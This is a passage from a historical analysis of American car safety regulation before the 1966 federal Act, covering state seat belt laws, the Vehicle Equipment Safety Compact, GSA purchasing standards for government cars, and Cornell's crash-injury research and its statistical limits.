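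The laws did get seat belts into cars. In Wisconsin, about 86 percent of the state's 1962 and 1963 cars had them, compared with 23 percent of out-of-state cars from the same years. But only about a quarter of the occupants of those Wisconsin cars wore them.

### Did the states make Detroit fit belts?

Howard Pyle, president of the National Safety Council and a former governor of Arizona, told a Senate subcommittee on February 2, 1966 that the state laws were the main reason the industry had adopted seat belts. He had an interest in crediting those laws, because he was arguing that the states should keep the leading role in traffic safety and used seat belts as an example of what states could do.

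The dates support him. Only five states had belt laws when Ford reportedly took its proposal to the AMA, but the number tripled within months. Ten more state laws took effect in January 1964, when the makers made their change. By then, keeping belts optional would have meant selling cars under one rule in 13 states and another in the rest.

At the same time, more buyers were choosing belts, which were cheaper to add now that cars had anchorages in the floor. In Congress, Representative John Kyl of Iowa had introduced a bill in January 1961 that would have required approved belts in every car sold across state lines. Some of Ford's competitors suspected that the company wanted to offset bad publicity from its racing program. Studebaker made belts standard on its own early in 1963, and its president said that customers so rarely asked to have them removed that it wasn't worth keeping figures.

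Rising demand cannot easily explain the timing, though. In 1963 about four in five full-size Fords and Chevrolets still left the factory without belts, even if dealers added some afterward. The major makers then switched belts from optional to standard all at once. A wave of laws with a common starting date explains that jump better than a slow change in taste, so Pyle was probably right about front belts.

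His claim would have been weaker if he had meant that one determined state was enough. *Texas Vehicle Equipment Safety Commission* (1978), a staff review for the Sunset Advisory Commission, which advises the Texas legislature on whether to keep state agencies, argued that when one state adopts an equipment rule, most manufacturers comply everywhere. Otherwise they would lose a market or have to make two versions. But Wisconsin's seat belt law didn't have that effect in 1961, because belts are easy to add to a finished car. A dealer could bolt a pair into a car sold in Wisconsin while identical cars went to Illinois without them.

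Making two versions of a steering column or a passenger compartment would have meant separate parts, tooling and tests, so a single large state might have had much more leverage over structural safety than over belts. The state laws of these years did not test that possibility because they dealt with equipment. To regulate structure, a state would have needed a specification that nobody had written.

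### New York's safety car

Edward Speno, a New York state senator, tried to fill that gap. He wanted the state to find out what a safe car would look like, rather than choose from devices that car makers already sold. New York hired an aircraft manufacturer, the Republic Aviation division of Fairchild Hiller, to study experimental safety cars. A federal catalog lists the result as *Experimental safety cars study*.

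The choice of contractor shows that a state without car engineers on its staff could still ask structural questions by hiring people who knew how to protect a human body in a moving vehicle and who did not depend on Detroit's carmakers for work. Liberty Mutual had done much the same when it used the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory for its Survival Cars.

In February 1966 Speno and two fellow legislators, Simon Liebowitz and Alexander Chananau, went to Washington to ask for $3.6 million in federal money to build 6 to 12 prototype safety cars, according to Aviation Week's *Safety Car Supporters Press for Federal, State Funds* (1966). That was $300,000 to $600,000 a car. By comparison, Liberty Mutual's whole ten-year project had cost $250,000.

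Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut, who chaired the hearings, thought the plan would probably get federal backing. The final report of New York's feasibility study was dated August 31, 1966, nine days before President Johnson signed the 1966 Act. The Act required any state standard covering the same aspect of performance as a federal standard to be identical to it. Once federal standards existed, New York could therefore no longer use its findings to set different rules on the same subjects. This displacement of state law by federal law is called preemption.

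The effort shows how cost discouraged even a willing state. New York's taxpayers would have paid for research into a safer car, though drivers everywhere would have benefited. This gave New York a reason to ask Congress for the money and other states a reason to wait.

### How the compact was supposed to work

The states tried to solve the problem of separate rules with a compact, a formal agreement that becomes law in each member state. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 85-684* (1958), approved on August 20, gave consent for any two or more states to cooperate on traffic safety and set up joint agencies. It listed uniform traffic laws, driver training, coordinated enforcement, and research into safe car design and human factors as areas for cooperation. It did not name equipment standards, but the list was open-ended.

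Weingroff describes a bill from Roberts, pending in the same session as the compact resolution, that would have required new cars to have "reasonable safety devices" chosen by the Secretary of Commerce. The bill failed, while both houses passed the resolution unanimously.

In 1961 the Western Governors' Conference and the Council of State Governments sponsored a model compact that proposed a Vehicle Equipment Safety Commission (VESC). The commission would write common rules for vehicle equipment, encourage the use of new safety devices, and leave enforcement to the states. New York joined first, in 1962. Texas and Washington followed in 1963 and Wisconsin in 1965, and by early 1966 a majority of states belonged.

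Each member state sent one commissioner, usually the holder of a post named in the state's law. Texas sent the head of inspection and planning at its Department of Public Safety. The members paid one third of VESC's budget in equal shares and the other two thirds according to how many vehicles each had registered.

Once VESC had approved a rule, it notified the member states. Under the text in the New Jersey Legislature's *2023 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2023), a state's vehicle agency had six months to adopt the rule through its normal legal procedures, which gave the rule the force of law. The agency could refuse only if it found, after a public hearing, that public safety required something different. It also had to give its reasons, which were open to review.

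This clever design made adoption the default and required any state that refused to explain itself in public. No state gave up its authority to another, yet a manufacturer could expect one set of rules across most of the country.

### What VESC issued

The compact worked slowly. VESC issued its first tire rule, V-1, on May 14, 1965, almost seven years after Congress had consented to the compact. The rule set minimum performance requirements and test procedures for new passenger car tires. VESC revised it that October and again on September 17, 1966, eight days after the federal Act became law.

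By 1970 VESC had produced four more recommendations, on retreaded tires, brake linings, safety glass, and towing devices and methods. Of the five subjects, only glass had much to do with the second collision. VESC wrote nothing in that time on belts, dashboards, steering columns, door latches or the strength of the passenger compartment.

Member states did not routinely adopt VESC's recommendations. The Sunset Advisory Commission's staff surveyed 29 of them and found that only Oklahoma, Maryland and New Jersey had adopted all five. Six others had adopted at least one, and 20 had adopted none. Texas was one of the 20, even though its commissioner supported the recommendations and served as VESC's vice-chairman.

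These figures make the compact look somewhat worse than it was before 1966, because they mostly cover years after the federal Act, when a state had less reason to adopt a rule that a federal standard might displace. A federal standard did displace V-1. *FMVSS Interpretation* (Schneider, 1972), a letter from the federal safety agency to tire makers, explained that a state standard had to match the federal one wherever both covered the same aspect of performance.

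V-1 also had some effect on the market. According to a letter in the files of NHTSA, the federal safety agency, tires carried a V1 mark to show that they complied, and someone was still asking about the mark in 1976. The Texas reviewers noted that at least one state had adopted each of VESC's recommendations, and they reasoned that this was enough to influence most manufacturers. But V-1 helped drivers keep control of the car and didn't protect them in a crash.

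Lack of money was a large part of the problem. Texas was the third-largest contributor from 1964 to 1970, and it paid $2,658 in 1964, roughly the price of an ordinary new car. Its share for 1966 was $3,420. If VESC had between 30 and 40 members that year and Texas had 6 to 8 percent of their vehicles, the formula implies a total budget of about $50,000 to $70,000. At that level, a full year's budget would have covered less than a quarter of the cost of one of Speno's prototypes. In 1978 VESC had two permanent staff positions.

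Beginning in 1970, seven states, including Texas, stopped participating actively in VESC. Some thought organizations with larger staffs could do the same work, and some legislatures did not provide the money. VESC ceased to exist in 1983 after years of funding problems.

### A buffer against Washington?

Ralph Nader thought VESC was deliberately weak. On February 10, 1966, he told Ribicoff's subcommittee that it was a "wholly unnecessary interlayer" between the states and the federal government, and that the industry had promoted it to hold off stronger regulation. He pointed out that AAMVA housed VESC in its Washington office. The Automotive Safety Foundation, which four car executives had founded in 1937 and which the industry partly funded, had given AAMVA money to promote VESC.

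In the *Vehicle Equipment Safety Compact*, as enacted by the North Carolina General Assembly, the member states found a "vital need" to cooperate in making their equipment laws uniform. When only four states had seat belt laws, each set different requirements. None of the four accepted the seal of the belt makers' own council as sufficient proof of quality, so a manufacturer with a good belt could still need four separate approvals.

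Both accounts are partly right. Keeping jurisdiction with the states was one of VESC's declared purposes, so it is fair to call it an alternative to federal regulation. The industry also found it useful. Time reported that car makers proposed in 1966 to work through VESC as part of a plan to police themselves, and that most of the senators found the plan unsatisfactory.

The financial link is weaker evidence than Nader suggested. Industry money for promotion does not show that the industry designed the compact, which governors' organizations had sponsored and Congress had invited, or explain why the states then gave VESC so little to spend. Roberts, who had fought the industry for years to get a federal law, became VESC's counsel in 1965 after losing his seat in Congress, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Epilogue* (2024). He may have misjudged VESC's prospects, but he is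 unlikely to have been acting for the car manufacturers.

VESC also did little to prevent federal regulation. Its first rule preceded the federal Act by only 16 months. Congress told the Secretary to consult VESC when writing federal standards, but did not accept it as a substitute for them. The stronger case against the compact is that from 1958 to 1965, politicians could point to it as a cooperative solution even though it had not yet produced a rule.

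### Too many authorities or too few engineers

The seat belt laws are evidence that split authority was not the main obstacle, since states were able to regulate a product sold nationally. Fifteen legislatures acted in about two years without waiting for VESC to harmonize their rules, and their laws probably changed what buyers got in other states too. Divided authority even helped at the start, because Wisconsin could go first without persuading anyone else.

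The successful state laws required equipment that others had already engineered. For seat belts, SAE had a specification and manufacturers had belts on sale, so a legislature only had to require them. Where no specification existed, as with harnesses in California, state regulation could make matters worse. Merging the fifty vehicle departments would not have solved this problem unless the merged department had also hired engineers and crash-tested cars.

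It is harder to tell a lack of will from a lack of money. Texas could have paid much more than $2,658, and New York could have funded a prototype or two. But most of the benefits would have gone to people in other states. Split authority did real damage here by giving each government a reason to leave expensive research to another.

It also gave federal officials a reason not to regulate. In 1959 the Bureau of Public Roads called federal authority "too remote and unwieldy for direct intervention" in highway safety. Two years later the Commerce Department opposed a federal standard for brake fluid because it thought the states were better placed to regulate it. Roberts told the department's witness that he was tired of holding hearings on small safety measures only to have Commerce recommend against them. Even when Commerce supported a federal standard for seat belt quality in 1962, it assured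 the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce that the bill left installation and use to the states, as was traditional.

So fragmentation mattered more as an argument against federal action than as a barrier to state action. The states had the legal power to require a safer car but no specification for one, while the federal government could afford the research but believed the job belonged to the states. Roberts's 1958 bill went against that belief by covering new cars in general. The narrower bill the House passed in 1959 applied only to cars the federal government bought. It took no power from the states, but AAMVA still objected.

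## Federal purchasing standards for government cars

A purchasing law can protect private buyers too, without taking authority from any state, if makers find it cheaper to build one version of a car than two. The government makes safety equipment a condition of sale, and a maker that wants the order fits the equipment to every car of that model. A state equipment law can affect cars sold in other states in the same way.

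### What a large buyer can compel

Suppose a safety feature costs c per car and private buyers will not pay extra for it. The maker sells N cars, and the government buys g of them. Fitting the feature to every car costs cN. Fitting it only to the government's cars costs cg plus F, the cost of keeping a separate version. Refusing to bid costs P, the profit on the government's order. The maker will fit the feature to every car only if cN is the smallest of these three costs.

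If the government ordered 3,000 cars of a model that sells 300,000, and the manufacturer made $100 on each, the order would bring in $300,000 in profit, or $1 for every car of that model. The manufacturer would therefore leave a feature that costs more than $1 per car off private buyers' cars, unless those buyers wanted it.

The theory poorly fits equipment that makers already sell as an option. A maker that offers optional padding already builds cars with and without it, so F is close to zero and the maker can pad only the government's cars. F is large for a new steering column, but the maker may then prefer to lose the government's order.

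The government's total car purchases are uncertain, but one order indicates their scale. *Government's Costly Requirements for Its Own Cars Hindering Sales* (Walberg 1968) describes a GSA purchase of 3,177 sedans in early 1968 for about $4.5 million. Americans were buying roughly nine million new cars a year, so this order was about 0.035 percent of the market. The government would have needed about 28 such orders a year to reach 1 percent.

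The government also paid low prices for its cars. For ten years the law had forbidden it to pay more than $1,500 for a new sedan, while dealers paid more than $1,900 for the intermediate-sized cars the government usually bought. GSA's average price was $1,383 in the fiscal year that ended two months before the Roberts law passed, which left $117 for any added equipment. Three years later the average had reached the limit. GSA usually received three or four bids, but only American Motors bid on the 3,177 sedans. Senator Ribicoff suspected an unpublicized boycott by Ford, General Motors and Chrysler. Heinz Abersfeller, who ran GSA's Federal Supply Service, said the three companies didn't bid because the price left makers little or no profit.

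So the government could get equipment that makers already sold, if the price limit allowed it. It had little hope of making a company develop a new part by threatening to buy elsewhere. Published requirements with a deadline could still embarrass a maker that sold the public a less safe car than it sold the government, but that pressure came more from politics and publicity than from the size of the order.

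### Roberts and his bill

Kenneth Roberts believed strongly in states' rights but was willing to take on large companies. In 1956, Weingroff writes, he won passage of a law, over the industry's objections, that required refrigerators to have doors a trapped child could open from inside. The reasoning was much the same as for crashworthiness, since children would keep climbing into abandoned refrigerators despite warnings, but manufacturers could change the doors.

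That June the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce set up a Special Subcommittee on Traffic Safety, chaired by Roberts. He opened hearings on July 16 and took testimony around the country from hundreds of witnesses, including surgeons, police chiefs and state officials. The subcommittee published its first report in January 1957. Only one of the 19 recommendations concerned the design of cars, and that one asked for more research. Most of the others dealt with drivers, roads, traffic law and public education. The members said they were not prepared to recommend federal regulation, but warned that demand for it would grow if the states continued to lag. Roberts also held five days of hearings on seat belts that year, recorded in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Automobile Seat Belts* (1957).

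A supporter of states' rights could back a purchasing bill because it regulated only the federal government's own spending. The House passed the bill by large majorities in 1959 and 1962, but it failed in the Senate both times. Nader blamed the car industry for these failures. The AMA had testified that "nationally recognized performance standards already are available" and that the bill would cause duplication and needless expense. The objection had some merit, since GSA later borrowed many of its tests from SAE. But the bill would have made some of SAE's voluntary practices a condition of selling cars to the government.

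In 1964 Roberts made a deal with Warren Magnuson, the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, that involved support for Magnuson's bill on medical care for commercial fishermen. The deal got the purchasing bill passed, and President Johnson signed the bill on August 30. In November Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for President, carried Alabama, and five of the state's Democratic congressmen, including Roberts, lost their seats. Roberts left the House on January 3, 1965, before GSA had published even a draft of the standards.

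*Public Law 88-515* (1964) barred the federal government from buying passenger vehicles without "such reasonable passenger safety devices" as the General Services Administration (GSA) required. GSA had a year to publish its first standards. Those standards, and any later changes to them, would take effect a year and 90 days after publication. The law covered all three branches of the federal government and the District of Columbia, but not vehicles for combat or military field training. It provided no money for research or crash tests.

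The word "devices" also limited the standards. GSA would have had to interpret it broadly to require a strong passenger compartment, which depends on the car's whole structure rather than on a part the maker can add.

### How GSA wrote the standards

Before the Roberts law, GSA already had authority to write standard purchase specifications under the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, as the agency pointed out while Congress was considering the bill. But it had asked only for safety equipment that makers supplied as standard or sold as options. Fragmented jurisdiction cannot explain why, for fifteen years, a single agency made little use of its legal power to demand crash protection in the cars it bought. The Roberts law added a duty to act and a deadline.

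GSA formed two advisory committees, one of federal agencies and one of car industry representatives. The industry representatives argued that the standards should cover only "proven" safety options. GSA published its draft in the Federal Register (1965) on January 26 and gave the public 30 days to comment. According to the notice, GSA had also consulted technical societies, trade associations and the medical profession.

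The draft's stated purpose was "the highest practical degree of uniformity and standardization" in safety devices. Uniformity made sense for a purchasing office because it let several makers compete for the same order. But if GSA wanted three or four bids, it could not require much more than the third or fourth maker was ready to build. The AMA's common timetables had the same weakness.

The draft contained 17 detailed standards, and the final version of June 30, 1965 kept the same 17 subjects. Seven of them bore directly on the second collision:

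- anchorages for seat belts
- padded dashboards and sun visors
- recessed instruments and controls
- impact-absorbing steering wheels and limits on the movement of the column
- safety door latches and hinges
- anchorage of the seats
- safety glass

Eight others mainly helped drivers avoid crashes: four-way flashers, dual brakes, a standard order for automatic gears, windshield wipers and washers, glare reduction, tires and safety rims, backup lights, and an outside mirror. The remaining two were standard bumper heights and exhaust emission control. GSA issued the list under both the 1949 and the 1964 laws, which probably explains why a list of safety devices included exhaust control. The list did not cover head restraints or the strength of the passenger compartment.

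### Two tests and a missing one

The January draft called for a test of the belt anchorages in the car's own structure. The tester had to belt a body-shaped block into each seating position and pull it at about 10 degrees from the horizontal. Each lap-belt anchorage had to hold 2,500 pounds, so the two for each person had to hold 5,000 pounds together. For a 170-pound passenger, that is the load at a deceleration of about 29 g, nearly twice the 15 g of the ideal 30 mph crash described earlier. The tester had to load every position on a seat at once, so the anchorages for three lap belts on a bench had to hold about 15,000 pounds in total. The floor was allowed to bend, but no anchorage could break or pull loose.

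This closed a gap in the state belt laws, under which a strong belt could still pull out of a weak floor. The draft also specified front shoulder-belt anchorages that would hold 1,500 pounds, before carmakers had settled on a harness.

The steering standard required two tests. In the first, a torso-shaped object weighing 75 pounds struck the wheel at 15 mph, and the force could not exceed 2,500 pounds. In the second, a car hit a barrier at 30 mph, and the top of the steering column could not move back more than 8 inches.

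These limits were modest. To stop a 75-pound object from 15 mph without exceeding 2,500 pounds of force, the wheel has to yield by at least 2.7 inches. The hub of Ford's 1956 deep-dish wheel sat six inches below the rim, so a wheel of that kind could in principle have passed without a collapsible column. In the earlier 30 mph example, the driver hits the wheel at about 21 mph, with twice the energy per pound of GSA's test. If the column moved 8 inches, it would take away two-thirds of the space in front of a driver who sits 0.3 m (about 12 inches) from the wheel. According to the text that J. J. Keller reproduces, the later federal standard for all new cars allowed 5 inches, though it kept the 2,500-pound limit on the wheel.

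Even so, the 30 mph barrier crash requirement was far more demanding for manufacturers than the state equipment laws. The other standards in the draft varied considerably in how much they measured.

| Item in the January draft | What the tester measured | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lap-belt anchorages | Pull on the car's structure | At least 2,500 pounds each |
| Steering wheel | Force from a 75-pound torso shape at 15 mph | At most 2,500 pounds |
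| Steering column | Rearward movement in a 30 mph barrier crash | At most 8 inches |
| Door latches | Steady pull lengthwise and sideways, fully latched | At least 2,500 and 1,700 pounds |
| Front seats and their adjusters | Steady load forward and backward | At least 20 times the seat's weight |
| Controls that a belted occupant's head was likely to hit | Force needed to push them flush or detach them | At most 40 pounds |
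| Dashboard padding | Nothing | None |

The padding standard required "energy absorbing cushioning material" along the top and upper edge of the dashboard, but it set no impact test, so GSA would have had trouble rejecting padding too soft to protect anyone. It also exempted the part of the panel in front of the steering wheel, and cars with a wheelbase of 101 inches or less. The draft set performance standards for other equipment, but for the dashboard, one of the surfaces a passenger's head was most likely to hit, it required only that padding be installed.

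GSA based its methods for anchorages, barrier crashes, latches and front seats wholly or partly on SAE's recommended practices. The states had also drawn on SAE's practices, but GSA attached the borrowed text to a contract.

### Did GSA weaken the final text?

Nader charged that GSA staff had expected to toughen the January draft substantially, but instead let company engineers see and comment on the final version until it went to the printer. The result, he wrote, was "even more accommodating to the industry". He told Ribicoff's subcommittee in February 1966 that from early 1965 the agency had moved away from independent specialists and relied on carmakers for its figures. He called the first year's work "more a ratification of existing vehicle levels" than an advance, and said that companies could use it to promote their options.

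The 17 headings did not change between January and June, so any weakening must have been in the tests, limits or exemptions. Weingroff's summary of the charge does not name a limit that GSA lowered. Nader's description of the drafting is specific enough to take seriously, but he was a critic who wanted a much stronger law, and his description is not enough to show how far the standards fell.

His complaint about existing options fits the padding, rear belt anchorages and outside mirrors, which makers already offered, but it fits dual brakes and the collapsible steering column less well. General Motors did not make those two standard across its range until the 1967 model year, for which GSA had written the standards. Even so, the standards may not have required a collapsible column, since a good wheel on an ordinary column might have met the January force limit.

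Industry representatives thought GSA should stay with proven features, and they had a practical case. The final text appeared about 15 months before it became binding, which is little time to design, test and tool a new structural part. GSA also depended on the industry for knowledge. *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements* (Bunch and Kubacki, 1978) found that the industry alone had done the research behind the later federal steering-column standard, and that it considered the standard good. An agency in GSA's position could either copy the manufacturers' figures or set stricter ones without being able to show that anyone could meet them.

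GSA stressed consultation in its own account of the program. Abersfeller presented the program to crash researchers at the ninth Stapp Car Crash Conference in *Federal program of automotive standards*, so the agency was not hiding its work from independent experts, but this does not show that it acted on their advice. Nader thought that GSA had at first worked sincerely and sought knowledge from many sources, which makes his criticism of the later drafting more credible. His view also suggests that the agency gave way under pressure and had not been captive from the start.

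### Did the list change cars sold to the public?

At the hearing on February 2, 1966, Howard Pyle of the National Safety Council saw no need for more federal legislation on vehicle design, because the Roberts law was in place and he thought GSA's standards were already prompting changes in all cars. "Well, it hasn't," Ribicoff replied. He asked whether Pyle believed the industry would have accepted some of the items on GSA's list if the subcommittee had not called carmakers to testify.

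The dates give each man some support. Ribicoff held his first hearing on March 22, 1965, eight weeks after GSA published its draft, so the carmakers already knew what the government wanted. But the final list and General Motors' appearance before the subcommittee both came that summer, so their effects are hard to separate.

The model years are better evidence of whether GSA's standards caused these changes. Padded dashboards and outside mirrors became standard across the industry on 1966 cars, a year before GSA's standards applied. A maker that only wanted to avoid building separate versions for the government and the public could have waited for the 1967 models. Makers therefore had another reason to act, and Ribicoff's hearings are a likely one. But General Motors introduced its new brakes and steering column on its 1967 cars, the model year GSA had specified. Time attributed General Motors'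 announcement of them to "continued pressure from the Government", which could mean the purchasing standards, the hearings or both.

The makers probably took GSA's list as a guide to what the federal government would accept, and the hearings made it hard to refuse. If so, the list had more influence than Ribicoff allowed. This also undermines Pyle's conclusion that the country needed no further law, because without the threat of a law the makers would have had little reason to give private buyers what the government, a small and unprofitable customer, had ordered.

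### Whether the route failed or was cut short

The General Services Administration's *Standard safety devices for automotive vehicles* (1965) took effect on September 28, 1966, according to its catalog entry. Nineteen days earlier, on September 9, Johnson had signed the 1966 Act to regulate everyone's cars. No government car had to meet the purchasing standards during the two years before they took effect.

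GSA seemed likely to ask for more with time. It published another rule on standard safety devices in July 1966 (Federal Register, 1966) and planned to require front head restraints on its 1968 cars. It also revised the steering standard, and *An Evaluation of Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (Kahane, 1981) traces the later rule for all cars to that revision. The built-in delay of a year and 90 days slowed the process, but if GSA had raised its demands every year, it could have moved well beyond the options of 1965.

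The 1966 Act left GSA free to go on demanding more than the legal minimum for government cars. U.S. Code's *Title 40, §17102* still requires those cars to carry the safety devices GSA prescribes. But by 1970 GSA had evidently stopped asking for more than the minimum. That year the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents for the federal government, urged it to "again undertake the promulgation of advanced safety standards" for its own vehicles, so that the Department of Transportation could learn from them before tightening the rules for all other cars.

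Congress therefore legislated before anyone could see the full effect of the purchasing standards, but GSA also let them lapse. The price limit would have been an obstacle either way, because GSA would have had to pay extra for a car better than those on the market, and by 1968 it could not pay what a dealer paid for an ordinary Chevelle.

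## What crash records could and could not show

GSA relied on car makers' figures partly because the government had few of its own. State agencies held millions of accident reports, but hardly anyone could use them to learn which parts of a car killed people, or whether one model protected its occupants better than another. By 1958 researchers at Cornell had good answers about which parts were deadly, but the public still did not know which models were safer.

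### What a police officer wrote down

In the 1950s, police officers at a crash mainly collected facts for the courts and the state's motor vehicle department. They noted the weather, the state of the road, and which driver had broken which law. Commerce Secretary John Connor, quoted by the Federal Highway Administration, said that accident reporting "tends to be in terms of traffic violations". He thought this habit and the legal idea of liability had encouraged the belief that drivers caused almost every accident.

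The usual crash report form did not record what each person had struck inside the car or how the passenger compartment had deformed, and it often omitted the car's model. So in 1949 Sergeant Paul had to ask Indiana's officers for extra detail.

The records were weak even as evidence about roads. B. J. Campbell, who ran accident research at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, complained at an April 1966 symposium (published as the National Academy of Engineering's *Traffic Safety*, 1967) that most record systems could not pinpoint where a crash had happened. He said the states made so little use of their reports that nobody knew whether collecting them was worthwhile.

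Better records had been an official aim for twenty years. Weingroff lists them among the subjects of the Action Program, a set of recommendations from President Truman's 1946 highway safety conference. In August 1965 Congress called on each state to have a safety program that included an effective accident records system. But House and Senate negotiators had removed the penalty, a loss of federal highway money, and Ribicoff thought this left little more than "a pious statement".

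The National Safety Council's yearly tables, which almost everyone quoted, did not separate deaths in passenger cars from deaths in trucks and buses. In his 1958 paper *Ejection and Automobile Fatalities*, Boris Tourin therefore had to estimate how many people died in cars in 1956. He started with about 40,000 deaths, subtracted 8,430 pedestrians and cyclists, and then took off a quarter of the remainder, because about a quarter of the vehicles in fatal accidents were not cars. That left 23,678, which he regarded as a minimum.

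### How Cornell collected its cases

Tourin worked for Automotive Crash Injury Research, the Cornell project that John Moore directed. The project issued its own forms instead of relying on police records. Irwin Bross described the procedure in *How To Cut the Highway Toll in Half* (1960). The sample included a crash if it happened in a chosen district, state troopers investigated it, and at least one person in the car was hurt. The trooper recorded the speed, the type of collision and where each person had been sitting, and photographed the car. The doctor who examined the injured filled in a separate medical form. Cornell's staff matched the two forms, checked them for errors and put the results on punch cards.

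Tourin had data on 3,261 cars with 7,337 occupants, from crashes in 14 states and the city of Minneapolis between the beginning of 1953 and May 1956. The Army's Surgeon General, the National Institutes of Health, Ford and Chrysler paid for the work. The foreword to *Automobile Side Window Glass*, a 1958 Cornell study of 715 accidents, gives the number of participating states as 16, and the project drew cases from 28 states over ten years.

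Tourin's sample had two limits. More than 90 percent of the accidents were rural, and rural crashes tend to be more severe. The study also included only accidents in which someone was injured, so it left out crashes in which the car protected everybody.

Suppose 100 drivers have identical crashes in model A, and 80 are hurt, 20 of them seriously. In the same crashes in model B, 60 are hurt, 15 of them seriously. Model B reduces both figures by 25 percent, but Cornell's researchers saw only the injured drivers, so they would have found that 25 percent were seriously hurt in each model. Their sample could completely hide an improvement that reduced minor and serious injuries by the same proportion. It was better at showing the effect of features such as door latches, which mostly affected the worst injuries.

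### Doors, belts and steering wheels

By 1961 the project had many more cases. John Garrett's *Evaluation of Effectiveness of Door Locks on Pre-1956 and Post-1955 Automobiles* (1962) covered 14,135 cars with 31,855 occupants.

| Subject | What Cornell's researchers found | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Door opening | One or both front doors opened in about 44 percent of cars, according to the 1954 study | Garrett |
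| Ejection | 13.6 percent of occupants went out through a door. Of these, 12.1 percent died, against 2.5 percent of those who stayed inside | Tourin |
| Door latches after 1955 | Door openings fell by 33 percent, ejections by 40 percent, and dangerous or fatal injuries by 12 percent | Garrett |
| Lap belts | Major and fatal injuries fell by about 35 percent, in a joint study with California | Garrett |

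The death rate among ejected people was almost five times that of people who stayed inside, but Tourin knew that this exaggerated the danger of ejection, since a violent crash is more likely both to open a door and to kill. He therefore sorted everyone by seat and by five grades of crash severity. In moderately severe crashes, for example, 6 of the 578 right front passengers who stayed in the car died, compared with 14 of the 115 who were ejected through the door. At the death rate of those who stayed inside, only 1.2 of the 115 would have died.

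Across all the groups, 53 deaths were expected among the ejected, but 121 occurred, so being thrown out a little more than doubled a person's risk of death. The 68 extra deaths were a quarter of the 268 deaths in the sample. Tourin applied that share to rural deaths nationally, guessed 10 percent for urban deaths, and concluded that keeping people inside their cars would save about 5,500 lives a year.

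Five grades of severity are fairly coarse, so some of the remaining difference could come from ejected people having been in worse crashes. Bross reported a finer check, using 180 combinations of speed, seat and type of collision. He found none in which ejected people did significantly better than people who stayed in the car, although many combinations contained few cases. The contrast was greatest in rollovers, where 14.1 percent of ejected people died, compared with 0.8 percent of those who stayed in the car.

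The new latches were a partial success. Garrett estimated that they would save about 1,800 lives a year once every car had them, roughly a third of the number Tourin thought possible. According to Bross, they held only about 25 percent better than the old latches in rollovers. He suspected that rollovers were hard to imitate in a laboratory and that the popularity of hardtops, whose roofs had weaker support, had cancelled part of the gain. Only records of real crashes could have revealed either problem.

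Belts were harder to study because so few people wore them. About 1,600 of the 54,000 vehicles in the California data, or 3 percent, had belts, and about a third of the people with a belt available were using it. Garrett thought perhaps two-thirds of the belts' benefit came from preventing ejection.

Cornell's analysts also ranked the steering wheel among the four leading sources of injury, along with ejection, the instrument panel and the windshield. William Haddon told the National Academy of Engineering symposium that roughly half a million drivers had been killed in the United States up to then. He said that, by a conservative estimate, badly designed steering assemblies had fatally injured at least a quarter of a million of them, but he did not show how anyone had reached that figure.

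Haddon's estimate looks too high against Tourin's cases. Of the 129 dead drivers whose cases Tourin could classify, 59 had gone out through a door and suffered their main injuries outside the car. For steering assemblies to account for half of the 129 deaths, they would have had to kill nearly all of the 70 drivers who died inside. The proportions may have been different in urban crashes. Haddon's estimate should not have been called conservative, although the steering column was a major cause of driver deaths on any reading of the evidence.

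### Makes without names

Cornell's researchers published their findings in a public health journal and in papers for engineers, and Moore testified to Congress, so the general results were public. But Tourin and Garrett pooled all American makes. Garrett noted that each manufacturer's latch was different, yet compared only cars from before and after the latches changed. Readers could learn that the new latches were better, but not which manufacturer's latch held best.

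Cornell probably had enough cases to tell whether front doors opened more often in General Motors' cars or Ford's. If the 5,529 newer cars in Garrett's sample matched the market shares of 1956, about 2,800 came from General Motors and 1,600 from Ford. Front doors opened in roughly 30 percent of the newer cars. At that rate, and with samples of that size, the standard error of the difference between the two makers (the typical error due to chance) would have been about 1.4 percentage points, so chance alone would rarely have produced a gap of four points.

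The project did study one make separately, and found that the 1956 Ford's latches and steering wheel had reduced injuries. The finding favored Ford, which helped pay for the research. There is no sign in these papers that a car maker asked Cornell to leave out names, but the researchers had reasons not to rank the makers, because the project depended on the companies' grants and the cooperation of their engineers.

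### Why comparing models was hard

Comparing whole car models by their death rates was much harder than comparing latches, because fatal crashes are rare. The Council counted about 48,000 traffic deaths in 1964, when Americans had about 90 million vehicles. That is 53 deaths per 100,000 vehicles. A model that was 25 percent safer would have had about 40 deaths per 100,000.

In a year, about 53 deaths would be expected among 100,000 cars of an average model and 40 among 100,000 of the safer one, a difference of 13. The standard error of that difference is the square root of the sum of the two totals, √(53 + 40), or about 9.7. The expected difference is therefore only 1.4 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large fairly often. Two years of records would bring the expected difference to 2 standard errors, the usual minimum for taking a difference seriously. A study would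 need about four years of records to have a good chance of reaching that minimum.

Even that is too optimistic, because the 48,000 deaths included pedestrians and people in trucks. If car occupants made up the same share of deaths as in Tourin's estimate, and there were 79 million cars, as Albaum reports for 1965, the rates fall to about 36 and 27 per 100,000 cars. After a year of data, the difference between them would be 1.1 standard errors. A reliable comparison would take about six years, and by then the maker would have replaced the model.

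Counting dangerous but survivable injuries along with deaths would have roughly halved the wait, since Tourin's colleagues had found that the two were about equally common. Counting minor injuries too would have given far larger numbers but might have been misleading, because a safer car often turns a serious injury into a minor one.

Differences in safety were easier to detect in large groups of cars. Ford built about 1.4 million 1956 model-year cars. If a rival had sold as many cars that were 25 percent safer, the difference in deaths would have exceeded four standard errors in a single year. The small number of deaths therefore explains why nobody could rate a slow-selling model, but not why nobody published comparisons of the biggest makes.

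Comparing the safety of car models required records that had not been brought together. *Accident Involvement and Crash Injury Rates* (1978), a later study by make and model, lists the necessary data: the number of accidents and injured drivers for each model, the number of those cars registered, and, for a rate per mile, the distance they travelled. Before 1966 an analyst would have had to assemble these figures from dozens of states, whose reports often omitted the model. The analyst would also have had to adjust for differences between drivers, because a car popular with young men will have more deaths than an identical one popular with retired couples.

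### Deaths per mile or deaths per person

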